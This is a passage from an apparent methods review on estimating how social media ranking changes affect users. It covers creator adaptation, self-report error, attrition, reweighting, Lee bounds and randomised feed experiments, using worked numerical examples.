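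Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define a bias as the experiment's effect minus the full-rollout effect. Here the bias is −4 − (−10) = 6. They work at Roblox, a gaming platform, and report on a redesigned thumbnail that reached different groups of users in two phases. Tests before each launch showed no significant effect, but analyses afterward showed an improvement. One explanation they suggest is that creators had by then made new images to suit the design. They give no effect sizes, and something else may have changed between the tests and the launches.

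Small experiments include some of the recommender's response. In the sleep-reminder experiment, for example, each user's recommendations could adapt to that user's behaviour. Creators' responses are mostly missing, because few creators would notice if 1% of their audience saw fewer of their posts.

A natural experiment that uses a comparison group on the same platform can also miss creators' responses. Suppose half the users get the new feed, and publishers respond by posting less about politics. The number of political posts people see might fall from 20 to 17 in the old feed and from 20 to 13 in the new one. Difference-in-differences gives −7 − (−3) = −4, because it subtracts the fall of 3 as a background trend even though the new feed caused it.

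A before-and-after study of the whole platform would include that fall, along with the effects of any election or scandal at the same time. To measure how much other people's feeds matter, Zheng and Zhao suggest comparing the estimated effect at different stages of a rollout, including when half of users have the new feed. If the effect grows with the share of users who have the new feed, that would suggest creators or the recommender are responding. The effect could also grow because more time has passed, so a better test would give different shares of users the new feed in separate markets at the same time.

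### Reporting short-run and long-run effects

The order of a feed can change overnight. The newspapers Shen studied seem to have changed their headlines within two weeks, while new publications may take years to appear and old ones years to close. Researchers should therefore report when they measured an effect and which of these responses had time to happen. Separate estimates for each week or month are more useful than one average. For the sleep reminders, a nine-week average would hide that the effect on night use fell from about 14% to under 4%.

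Researchers should also report how many users had the new feed, because a long study does not necessarily capture creators' responses. Facebook's well-being survey about the 2018 ranking change used a comparison group that had been held back from the change for six months, so it gives a fairly long-run estimate of how having the new feed affects a user. But the held-back users still saw posts from publishers and friends who may have adapted to the new ranking. Any benefit or harm from those posts would have reached both groups, so the comparison would not have measured it.

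Long-run estimates of a platform-wide change also need wider ranges, because the outcome has had more time to drift for other reasons. If platform use could plausibly drift by 0.5 points a week in either direction, an estimated effect of 10 points after two weeks has a range of 9 to 11, before allowing for sampling error. An estimate of 15 points after 26 weeks has a range of 2 to 28.

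## Combining trace data, surveys and interviews

Weekly view counts can show that the effect of a new feed fades after a month, but not whether people got used to the feed, stopped noticing it or never cared. Some researchers therefore combine digital trace data, the records people leave by using a service, with surveys and interviews. Testing a claim against sources with different weaknesses is called triangulation.

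Trace data can record what appeared on a person's screen and what they did next. Surveys record attitudes and feelings, such as trust in news or loneliness, which leave no reliable trace in a log. Interviews record what people noticed and the reasons they give for their actions. If someone stops opening an app at night, the logs look the same whether the feed got duller or they had a baby, and asking them is the quickest way to find out the reason.

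### What people misremember and what logs miss

Asking people how much they use a platform is cheaper than logging it, but their answers are inaccurate. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use. The average correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The rest were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, so no standard correction would fix them. People frequently check their phones for a few seconds while doing other things, and these checks are hard to count from memory.

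Errors this large can hide real relationships. Suppose well-being correlates at −0.10 with actual use, and the errors in self-reports are unrelated to well-being. Using self-reports instead of logs would shrink the correlation to about −0.04 (−0.10 × 0.38). A researcher would then need about 5,400 people, instead of 780, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The wording of the question also affects how accurately people answer. In *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) asked each of 49,934 Facebook users in 15 countries one of ten questions and compared the answers with Facebook's server logs. The table shows five of the ten questions.

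| Question | Answers that were too high | Average error | Correlation with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day, typed in | 89% | 189 minutes | 0.29 |
| Hours and minutes a day in the past week, typed in | 86% | 256 minutes | 0.24 |
| Minutes a day in the past week, typed in | 52% | 88 minutes | 0.25 |
| Time a day in the past week, choice of six ranges | 39% | 1.2 ranges | 0.40 |
| Visits a day, choice of five ranges | 18% | 1.0 range | 0.42 |

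If a survey team switched from asking about hours of use to asking about minutes in the same month as a ranking change, it would probably record a large fall in use, even if nobody's habits had changed.

If the wording of a survey question stays the same, comparing answers from before and after an event removes some of the error in self-reported use. Someone who always adds 30 minutes will still report the right change, but someone who always reports one and a half times the true figure will report a fall of 10 minutes as 15. The comparison is least reliable when the event changes the error. For example, after a month of news stories about addictive feeds, people may give higher estimates of the same amount of use.

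Logs have errors too. Facebook's log stopped counting after 30 seconds without a tap, scroll or keystroke, so it could miss most of a five-minute video that someone watched without touching the screen. Some of the apparent over-reporting may therefore be time that the log missed. Ernala and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day and monitoring software recorded 26, but the software ran only on laptops.

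Records that users download from a platform and donate to researchers pose a further problem because their detail and completeness differ between platforms and can change over time (*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, 2026). If a platform starts including a new type of video in its exports in the month it changes its ranking, viewing will appear to jump. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes a check in which the researchers recorded their own screens while watching TikTok, requested their data from the company and compared the two. Repeating this check before and after a ranking change would show whether the export had changed as well.

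The same study compared donated TikTok records with what the donors said about their use. For about 60% of donors, the logged time fell within the range they had chosen, allowing a margin of 25%. Almost all the others overestimated their use. The researchers still relied on the donors' answers to questions about addiction, because the logs contain no direct sign of harm.

### Why the survey has to start before the change

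Platforms keep logs whether or not anyone is planning a study, but users' attitudes go unrecorded unless someone asks about them at the time. People asked in June how much they trusted the news in January will answer partly from how they feel in June. Researchers therefore need a panel that is already running when the algorithm changes, in which the same people answer the same questions in repeated rounds, called waves.

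An existing panel also lets researchers define who counts as a user before the platform changes. Suppose a platform has 60 liberal and 40 conservative users, and 20 of the liberals leave after a new owner takes over. The conservative share rises from 40% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who identified users only after the takeover could mistake this rise for persuasion.

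In *Buying Followers*, Serlin and Yorgason (2026) used the Pew Research Center's long-running American Trends Panel to study Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Pew had asked panel members in May 2021 how often they used Twitter, and it asked 145 questions on political and social issues both before and after the sale. Serlin and Yorgason grouped 8,362 people by their Twitter use in 2021 and kept them in those groups even if their use later changed. After the sale, daily users' answers moved 0.036 standard deviations in a conservative direction relative to everyone else's, with a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.06. Liberals were also more likely to stop using Twitter.

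Having many waves let the researchers check for earlier trends. Daily users had not been moving to the right before the sale, and in the simplest analysis they may have been moving slightly to the left. Users of other social networks who did not use Twitter daily showed little or no shift, so a general change among social media users is an unlikely explanation. However, the largest shifts were on race and economic fairness, and American opinion on race had shifted a lot in 2020, so some daily users may have been moving back from positions they took that year.

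The result also can't be attributed to ranking alone, because Musk restored banned accounts and dismissed half the staff as well as changing the feed, and the panel data don't show what anyone saw. The panel measures the effect of the whole takeover on people who had been daily users, including those who left.

The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) surveys a panel of US adults about their experiences on each platform they use, including whether in the past 28 days they have seen content they consider "bad for the world" or learned something useful. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* covers six waves of the survey between March 2023 and January 2025. In the last wave, 33% of X users reported seeing content they considered bad for the world, the highest rate of any service. X's rate had not changed significantly since the first wave.

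The first wave came about five months after Musk bought Twitter, so researchers can't use the index to measure how the purchase changed users' experiences. But the sixth wave ended on 4 January 2025, three days before Meta announced that it would recommend more political content, so researchers can use it as a baseline for studying Meta's changes that month.

Because the question covers 28 days, someone who answers ten days after a new ranking takes effect is describing 18 days of the old feed and 10 of the new. The sixth wave also took nearly 12 weeks to complete, so researchers would need the date of each answer. Only current users answer the questions about a platform. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly US users over the six waves, and if the unhappiest left, a steady 33% could hide a feed that was getting worse. Following the same people from wave to wave would help reveal this.

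Researchers who start a survey after a change can still ask people what they remember noticing, along with facts that don't depend on remembering a mood, such as which phone they had. They can also ask for old platform records. For example, collecting the lists of followed pages used in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* took each person less than five minutes. But no later survey can recover what those people thought about politics years earlier.

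### Facebook feeds in Georgia

Recordings of feeds, like surveys, have to start before the change. Facebook stopped running political ads around the US presidential election of November 2020, then allowed them again in Georgia on 16 December, before two runoff elections in early January that would decide control of the Senate. The Markup, a US news organisation, had been recording feeds in the state since late November. Its *In Georgia, Facebook’s Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* reports on 58 Facebook users there who were paid to let software called Citizen Browser record their feeds.

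Before 16 December, almost all the election-related posts in these feeds linked to traditional news sites. Afterwards, just over a third of the sites that appeared most often were partisan campaign sites that were buying ads. Facebook replied that people see more political content everywhere as an election approaches.

That objection is reasonable for any claim about political content in general, but weaker for the finding about ads, because campaigns could not have bought them in Georgia in early December however close the election was. The Markup also says that partisan content "elbowed out" news, which is harder to establish from percentages. If a feed contained 60 election posts from news sites in each half of the month, and 30 ads appeared in the second half, the news share would fall from 100% to 67% even though the number of news posts stayed the same. Counts of news posts would show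 whether they actually declined. Comparing ads with unpaid political posts would also help, since the approaching election should have increased both.

The panel was small and leaned Democratic. Of the 54 people who sent at least two sets of data in December, 20 saw no election-related posts, so the findings depend on at most 34 people. About 60% of the panel had voted for Joe Biden, compared with 49.5% of Georgia voters. The event changed what advertisers could buy, so it provides no evidence about how Facebook ranks ordinary posts.

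One Georgia resident, who had voted on the first day of early voting, told The Markup that about half the ads in their feed were for the two Democratic candidates. A record of the feed would show heavy exposure to campaign ads, but only an interview could reveal that the ads came too late to affect this person's vote.

### Logs and surveys from the same Twitter users

Citizen Browser recorded feeds but did not track opinions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, collected both from 243 US users of Twitter/X in late 2023. They call the study a sociotechnical audit, an examination of both what an algorithm shows people and how they respond. A browser extension recorded every tweet that appeared on participants' screens for three weeks. In the first week, participants used the site as usual. In the second, the extension restricted each person to either the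 algorithmic or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other. Participants answered a survey at the start and after each week. Random assignment makes this an experiment rather than a natural experiment, but researchers could collect the same data around a platform's own ranking change.

In the logs, news links made up 3.26% of tweets in the chronological timeline and 0.94% in the algorithmic one. With the algorithmic timeline, people loaded about 700 more tweets in a week and liked, retweeted or commented on about 20 more. But survey answers showed no significant difference between the two timelines in satisfaction, trust in the news or its perceived credibility.

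The survey did detect some differences in what people saw. When the news links in their timelines were more conservative, people tended to say so. But those who saw more reliable news, as rated by an outside company, rated it slightly less credible. A researcher who had only the survey and used perceived credibility to measure news quality would have got the direction of the difference wrong.

Small changes in attitude could still have gone undetected. If a person's answers in successive weeks had a correlation of 0.7, the study, which 218 people finished, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. Ranking changes have typically shifted broad outcomes by a third of that or less. One week with each timeline is also very little time for trust in news to change.

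Average satisfaction with Twitter was 3.38 out of 5 after the ordinary week, 3.23 after the chronological week and 3.21 after the algorithmic week. Satisfaction was lower by about as much with either timeline, so people may have disliked losing the choice between them, which 43% had used in the first week. If Wang and colleagues had tested only the chronological timeline, they might have concluded that people dislike it. The ordinary week always came first, so satisfaction may also have fallen over time for other reasons.

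### How users explain what they see

Users can't observe a ranking system, so they form what researchers call folk theories from what appears on their screens. A common one is the shadowban, in which a platform secretly reduces the reach of someone's posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which people who thought they had been shadowbanned most often cited a drop in engagement as the sign (44%).

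Ibrahim and Girmay tested the belief that TikTok suppresses one side of political disputes. In April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. Accounts on opposing sides did not differ significantly in reach relative to their follower counts. This makes a large penalty against one side unlikely, though TikTok could still have held back particular videos. When a creator describes a shadowban in an interview, it is therefore good evidence that they believe it happened, but weak evidence that TikTok ranked their videos lower.

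Creators act on such beliefs, so a researcher with only the logs might see fewer political videos without knowing why. Timing affects interviews as well as surveys. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021), a study of LGBTQ+ users, describes how people have to keep revising their theories as platforms change. An interview a year after a ranking change may therefore record the user's latest theory instead of the one they acted on at the time.

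### Reactions to the announcement

People can also react to a ranking change that has not happened. On 5 February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would reorder its timeline by relevance, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything*, analysed 102,827 English-language tweets from the following days. Their classifier labelled 74% of them negative and 0.2% positive. Nearly all the protesters were judging a feed they had never used. Twitter never made the change the article described. According to Know Your Meme, it released a ranked timeline as an option in mid-February, and the wider switch that Dujeancourt and Garz studied came in March.

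Most users who opposed the algorithm had only a vague idea of what it would do. Only about 22% of the tweets expressed a theory about this. Roughly a quarter of those named something the algorithm might favour, such as tweets that were popular, suited the company or were rated as relevant to the user. Most of the others described the algorithm as a general threat or as the opposite of chronological order.

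The more specific complaints are useful because researchers can test them. Many people feared that Twitter would stop working for live sport and breaking news, so researchers could measure how old tweets are when users see them during a match. *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, a study of similar protests against Instagram's ranked feed, found objections that the ranking served commercial interests and favoured the mainstream. Researchers could start checking those claims by measuring the proportion of ads and the sizes of the accounts in people's feeds.

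Protest tweets are a poor measure of how many people object to a change, because those who don't mind it have little reason to post about it. DeVito and colleagues looked for hashtags praising Twitter and found few, but we can't tell from this how many users were indifferent.

A protest can also distort a survey's baseline. Suppose average satisfaction with a platform is 3.6 out of 5 before an announcement, 3.3 after it and 3.4 once the new ranking is in place. A researcher who first surveyed users after the announcement would conclude that the ranking raised satisfaction by 0.1, while one who started before it would find a fall of 0.2. A researcher with all three waves could see that satisfaction fell before anyone's feed changed. The later rise could be an effect of the new ranking, or people may have calmed down.

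The sale of TikTok's US business in January 2026 provoked a similar reaction, with creators warning of future censorship under the new owners, who included the software company Oracle (Fortune, 2026). It was not yet clear how those owners would change the algorithm (Allyn, 2026). The Associated Press reported in *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) that a power cut at a data centre then caused a fault that showed some creators zero views on videos that people had watched. A creator who reported zero views that week would have been accurately describing an incorrect display.

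Newsday cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that people deleted the app 130% more often between 22 and 26 January than in the previous 30 days. Average daily users rose by 2% over the same period. Neither figure is evidence about the ranking, but the count of daily users shows that most people stayed, whereas deletions alone would suggest that many were leaving.

### One ranking change with three possible results

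Suppose a platform announces on 1 March that it will show less political content, and changes its ranking on 15 March in one country but not in a similar one. A panel of 1,000 people in each country has been sharing feed logs and answering a monthly survey since the previous autumn. Researchers also interview 40 people in the affected country. The table gives three invented results, each measured as a change relative to the comparison country. The survey figures have a margin of error of 4 points.

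| Result | Political posts per 100 seen | People who feel worn out by politics | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources agree | −8 | −6 points | Most noticed fewer political arguments |
| Only the logs move | −8 | 0 points | Few noticed anything |
| Only the survey moves | 0 | −6 points | Many mentioned the announcement |

If all the sources agree, the simplest explanation is that the ranking reduced exposure to politics and people felt better as a result. Fatigue should then fall after 15 March and not in the two weeks before. An election that ended in only one of the countries could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would still need to rule out concurrent events.

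If the logs change but the survey answers don't, the ranking changed what people saw, but there is no sign that it changed how they felt. The survey's margin of error makes a fall of 6 points unlikely but doesn't rule out a fall of 2. The effect may also take more than a month to develop. Interviews can help explain the result. If people say they always scrolled past political posts, removing those posts is unlikely to have much effect. But a change can affect people who don't notice it, so if they don't mention it, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

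If the survey answers change but the logs do not, the new ranking is an unlikely cause and the announcement is a more likely one. People who hear that a platform is cutting politics may feel relieved before anything changes, or may judge the same feed more kindly. The researchers could check whether the fall in the survey measure came between 1 and 15 March and whether it was confined to people who had heard the news. Before ruling out the ranking, they should also check whether the logs could have missed a change in the feed. A browser extension would miss a change made only in the phone app, and a count of political posts would miss a switch from angry posts to calm ones.

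### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between sources is more convincing when their errors have different causes. Suppose each of three sources has a 20% chance of showing an effect when there is none. The chance that all three do so is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20%, the same as for a single source, if one shared flaw causes all the errors.

Studies that combine trace data, surveys and interviews often collect all three from the same people, so the sources can share the same bias. For example, people willing to install tracking software may pay unusual attention to their feeds. Surveys and interviews are also both limited by memory. If a newspaper reports that a platform is demoting political posts, readers may say in both that they have noticed it. Forty people repeating the same article provide much less evidence than forty independent accounts.

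If researchers choose interviewees because their survey answers changed, the interviews will almost certainly agree with the survey. A better approach is to pick interviewees from the logs, including people whose feeds changed a lot and people whose feeds hardly changed, and to wait until they have said what they noticed before mentioning the ranking. An independent source would be better still, which for the invented study could be a survey of randomly chosen people who had never shared their logs. Interviews with former users would also help, since these people appear in neither the platform's current logs nor a survey of its current users.

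## Who is observed and who drops out

A survey of a platform's current users misses anyone who disliked a new ranking enough to quit. Quitting is one of four kinds of selection that can make the people in a study differ from the people researchers want to know about:

- Using the platform: Serlin and Yorgason note that Twitter's users were more interested in politics than users of other social networks. They suggest that a similar change on a less political service such as Snapchat might shift opinions more reliably.
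- Choosing the feed: people who open a science feed were probably interested in science already.
- Agreeing to be studied: people who share their records may trust researchers more than those who refuse.
- Leaving after the change: the users who remain may be those who liked the new ranking or didn't mind it.

### How an average can change when no individual does

Suppose 50 of a platform's 100 users rate it 4 out of 5 and the other 50 rate it 2, for an average of 3. After a ranking change, 20 of the users who rated it 2 quit, and nobody changes their rating. The average among the remaining 80 is 3.25, so a survey of current users would show higher satisfaction even though no user became more satisfied.

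Following the same people removes this false rise. The 80 who stayed also averaged 3.25 before the change, so the researcher would correctly find that their satisfaction did not change.

But that finding applies only to those 80. Suppose the new ranking lowered the other 20 people's rating from 2 to 1, and they quit because of it. The average effect on the original 100 users would be −0.2, while the people who stayed would still show no change. To find the effect on everyone, the researcher would have to keep surveying people after they quit.

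### Who left X

Twitter's mix of users changed within months of Elon Musk's purchase in October 2022. The COVID States Project's *Twitter, Social Media, and Elon Musk* compares a survey from just before the sale with one from the following December and January. The share of Americans using Twitter fell from 32.4% to 29.5%, and the share of Democrats using it fell from 38% to 33%.

Many people also stayed but posted less. Pew Research Center found that 80% of the most active users remained among the most active after the purchase, but that this group's average number of tweets fell by about 25%.

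A change in who posts can alter a platform's content much more than a change in who visits it. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used large national election surveys to estimate the political balance of X's users and of their posts. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters'. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, although X's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. A researcher who collected posts in both years would therefore find a large move to the right, even if no one who posted had changed their opinions.

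Törnberg's analysis does not follow individuals, so it can't distinguish Democrats who left or went quiet from users who switched parties, but Serlin and Yorgason's panel can. People who used the site daily in both 2021 and March 2024 moved further to the right than the 2021 daily users did on average. Those who had stopped using it daily showed no change relative to non-users. Some people's answers therefore did change, but this comparison can't show that staying on the site caused the change, because people whose views were already moving to the right had more reason to stay.

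### Why early results can mislead

People quit at different times, so the mix of users can keep changing long after the ranking has stopped changing. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows with a theoretical model how this can reverse a result.

In the model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and existing users are more likely to quit if their recommendations are poor. Recommendation quality is 0.75 out of 1 for one group and 0.25 for the other. Equal numbers join each group, but users with better recommendations stay longer and so make up 75% of the total.

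In Ma's simulation, a new recommender raises quality for the badly served group by 75%, to 0.44, and lowers it for the well-served group by 6.25%, to 0.70. The figures in the table follow from Ma's equations.

| | Old recommender | New recommender, at first | New recommender, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in the well-served group | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Average recommendation quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
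| Total users (old level = 100) | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |

Average recommendation quality rises at once and then falls below its old level, although neither group's recommendations change again. It falls because the badly served group grows while the well-served group shrinks. The total number of users rises by about 0.6% over the first two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh.

The gain appears first because badly served users had been quitting quickly, so better recommendations soon keep more of them. Well-served users tend to stay for many periods, so a slightly higher chance of quitting takes longer to reduce their numbers. If a period is a month, as Ma suggests for a service that bills monthly, a six-month study would find more users under a recommender that eventually leaves the service with fewer.

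Ma's model shows that this reversal is possible, but it contains no platform data, so it can't show how common the reversal is. It assumes that people who quit never return and that the recommender doesn't affect how many people join. The reversal also requires an unusual combination of effects: the badly served group's percentage gain must be more than nine times the other group's percentage loss. A researcher who could identify the two groups would avoid the problem by reporting their results separately.

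### People who choose a feed

When users choose their own feed, researchers often try to find similar people who did not choose it. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Cultivation* to learn whether people start to write like the feeds they use. They studied Bluesky, a social network where users can opt into feeds that independent developers and communities maintain.

Pal and colleagues' dataset covers 235 million posts by 4 million users, up to March 2024. They studied a news feed, a science feed and Blacksky, a feed centred on Black users. The data don't record who viewed a feed, so they counted a user as exposed from the first time that user liked, reposted, bookmarked, quoted, commented on or posted something in it. Control users never did any of these things. The researchers gave each control user a placebo start date, drawn from the dates on which exposed users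 first engaged.

They then used at least 30 days of each person's earlier activity to estimate a propensity score, the probability that someone with that history would engage with the feed. The 520 matching variables included how often people posted, how long they had been on Bluesky, the phrases they used and the psychological categories of their words. The researchers compared exposed and control users within 15 bands of the score. After matching, each feed had 56,000 to 95,000 exposed users and slightly more controls.

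The table gives the difference between exposed and control users after the start date. The similarity figures are in standard deviations.

| | News | Science | Blacksky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the feed's style | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.43 |
| Similarity to the feed's content | +0.40 | +0.51 | +0.19 |
| Use of "I" | −25% | −16% | −5% |
| Internet slang | −47% | −38% | −32% |

Matching made the groups much more alike. Afterward, no matching variable differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations for news and science, but six did for Blacksky, with differences of up to 0.21.

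Matching can remove only the differences that researchers measured before the start date. Suppose two people have posted about the same things for a month, and one of them then starts a biology degree. That person will probably start liking posts in the science feed and writing more like a scientist, even if the feed has no influence. Posting in a feed also counted as exposure, so some people's writing may have changed before the exposure that supposedly changed it.

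Other features of the study could also have affected the estimates:

- Earlier gaps: Pal and colleagues compared the groups only after the start date, and they do not list similarity to the feed among their matching variables. Some of the gap may therefore have existed already. Difference-in-differences would have subtracted it.
- Timing: for the science feed, the share of exposed users who had reached their start date differed at one point by 19 percentage points from the share of controls who had. The two groups' "after" periods may therefore have covered different news.
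- Silent users: researchers can measure language only for people who keep posting, so anyone who joined a feed and then only read it is missing.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not establish true causality". Their results are good evidence that people who engage with a feed write more like it than otherwise similar people do, but not that the feed made them do so.

### People who refuse to share their data

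Studies that rely on donated records lose many people who say they are willing to take part. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79% of 913 German Facebook users agreed to download two sets of records and share them, but only 345 people (38% of the 913) succeeded. Of the 41 who explained why they hadn't, 83% reported technical problems. All 913 belonged to an online panel and had already let researchers install tracking software, so the general public would probably donate less often.

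Attitudes also affected who donated. Among willing users, each extra point of trust in researchers on an 11-point scale raised the probability of a successful donation by 2 percentage points, while each extra point of trust in Facebook lowered it by 3. Keusch and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted Facebook may have been curious about what it knew about them. Donors and non-donors reported using Facebook about equally often, so who donates is less of a concern for a study of time spent on the site than for a study of attitudes. People who distrust Facebook may be quicker to blame it when their feed changes.

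A before-and-after study may need the same people to donate their platform data twice. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which 2,318 German users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube were invited to donate, and 12.8% did so for at least one platform. About six months later, 68% of those donors did not donate again. Of the 49 people who had donated TikTok records, only eight donated them both times. Younger people were also more likely to drop out of the survey, so a difference between the two rounds could reflect an older sample rather than a change in behaviour.

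Collecting a longer history in one donation would reduce the need for a second, but *How Much Data Should I Request* (2026) found that requests covering longer periods increased dropout, largely because Facebook and Instagram took longer to deliver the data.

Some donors also withhold part of their records. Wedel and Ohme let people delete entries before sharing them, and about 13% of donors in the first round did. They tended to remove searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed, while nobody deleted TikTok viewing history. Donated records may therefore cover what people watched more completely than what they searched for.

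Comparing platforms is even harder because the predictors of data donation differ between them, as *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* reports. If TikTok donors are unusually interested in politics and YouTube donors are not, an election could affect the two groups differently, and that difference could be mistaken for the effect of a ranking change.

### Reweighting

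Reweighting gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose half of a platform's users are under 30, but only 20% of donors are. After a ranking change, daily use falls by 10 minutes among younger donors and 2 minutes among older ones. The unweighted average is a fall of 3.6 minutes (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). Weighting the two groups equally, to match the platform's users, gives a fall of 6 minutes.

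This is correct only if donors in each age group responded to the change in the same way as people of the same age who refused, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It would fail if younger donors were more worried about their screen time than other young people and therefore cut their use more. Zaman and colleagues' weights for their Facebook donors depend on the same kind of assumption.

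The assumption becomes more plausible when researchers know more about the people who refused. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) therefore recommends asking everyone to complete a questionnaire as well. If the questionnaire measures trust in Facebook, researchers can adjust for donors' lower trust in it.

A questionnaire may show that data donors differ from other respondents in the outcome under study. In a survey of older adults, Keusch et al. (2025) found that people who donated smartphone data reported better health and more physical activity than the sample as a whole. Adjusting such a sample for age and sex alone would be a weak correction.

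### Bounds for dropout

Researchers can also calculate how much dropout could have changed a result. A simple approach is to carry each dropout's last answer forward. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) did this in its main analysis, but notes that the method assumes the treatment had no effect on people who quit. In a study of a new feed, that assumption is least plausible for people who quit because they hated the feed.

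The same study reports Lee bounds, which replace this assumption with a weaker one. Suppose a platform randomly gives 125 people the new feed and leaves another 125 with the old one. In a later survey, 100 people with the old feed answer, and 60 of them (60%) are satisfied. Only 80 people with the new feed answer, and 56 (70%) are satisfied. The new feed appears to raise satisfaction by 10 percentage points.

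The new feed seems to have driven away 20 people who would have answered had they kept the old one. The old-feed group should contain about 20 people like them, but nobody knows which ones. If all 20 are dissatisfied, removing them leaves 60 satisfied people out of 80, or 75%, and the effect is −5 points. If all 20 are satisfied, 40 out of 80 remain, or 50%, and the effect is +20 points. The true effect is therefore between −5 and +20 points, before allowing for sampling error. As *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains, this range applies only to people who would have answered with either feed.

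The calculation assumes that the new feed may have driven some people away but didn't keep anyone who would otherwise have left. Ma's simulated recommender violates this assumption because it keeps more of the badly served users and loses more of the well-served ones. If the two effects cancelled out, response rates would be equal and the bounds would shrink to a single number, even though the groups no longer contained the same kinds of people. In a natural experiment, researchers must also assume that the groups were comparable to begin with.

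Lee bounds can be useful when an effect is large, although Okamoto (2023) notes in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* that researchers often consider them too wide to be informative. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on how people work with AI, estimated an effect of −4.96 on one task, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34. Both bounds were negative, even though dropout was severe enough to require trimming 24% of one group. On another task, the estimate was +0.77 with bounds of −1.58 and +1.90, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

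### Intention-to-treat comparisons

An intention-to-treat comparison keeps everyone in the group they belonged to before the change, even if they left the platform or never used the new feed. Serlin and Yorgason's main estimate is of this kind, so it averages over the daily users who stayed and those who left.

This keeps the groups the same when people leave the platform, but researchers still need to measure the people who left. They can do that with a survey panel but not with the platform's own logs. People can also leave the panel, and Serlin and Yorgason's sample contains only people who answered questions both before and after the purchase. The comparison still needs parallel trends, because daily users had chosen to use Twitter.

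An intention-to-treat estimate is usually smaller than the effect on people who experienced the new feed. Dividing it by the share who stayed would give that larger effect only if leaving itself had no effect. That is doubtful for Twitter, because Democrats who stopped using it daily became much less favourable to the Republican Party, while those who stayed showed no such change. Leaving may have changed their views, for example by taking them to networks with fewer Republicans, or they may have left because they increasingly disliked the party.

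## Randomised feed experiments as a check

Serlin and Yorgason had to compare people who had chosen to use Twitter with people who hadn't. Researchers who assign feeds at random avoid this problem because their groups initially differ only by chance and then experience the same elections and news. A randomised experiment can therefore show whether a natural experiment's estimate was roughly right, provided both tested the same change. They seldom do, and a platform can also alter its ranking during an experiment, as Facebook did in 2020.

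### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first. A comparison group on each platform kept the algorithmic feed. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), both platforms invited US adults in August 2020 through messages at the top of their feeds. Participants agreed to share records of their activity, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys. The journalist Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

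The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on them each day than the average US user, compared with 37% more for people with the chronological feed. That is a drop of about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Both groups were unusually heavy users, so the researchers weighted their main results to resemble the wider population. Some of the lost time went to other services with their own recommenders. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole study.

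Facebook feeds also changed in content:

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Untrustworthy content rose the most in percentage terms, but this amounted to fewer than two extra posts in every 100. On Instagram, political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%, while uncivil content did not fall.

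Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation and to leave people less informed about the campaign and less politically active. The surveys showed no significant change in any of these, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

A study of this size would probably have detected a large effect on attitudes. With 10,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, though uneven groups and weighting would raise that threshold. The researchers suggest that three months may have been too short to change attitudes. They also point out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm had already influenced which posts those friends saw and shared.

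### Facebook's emergency changes

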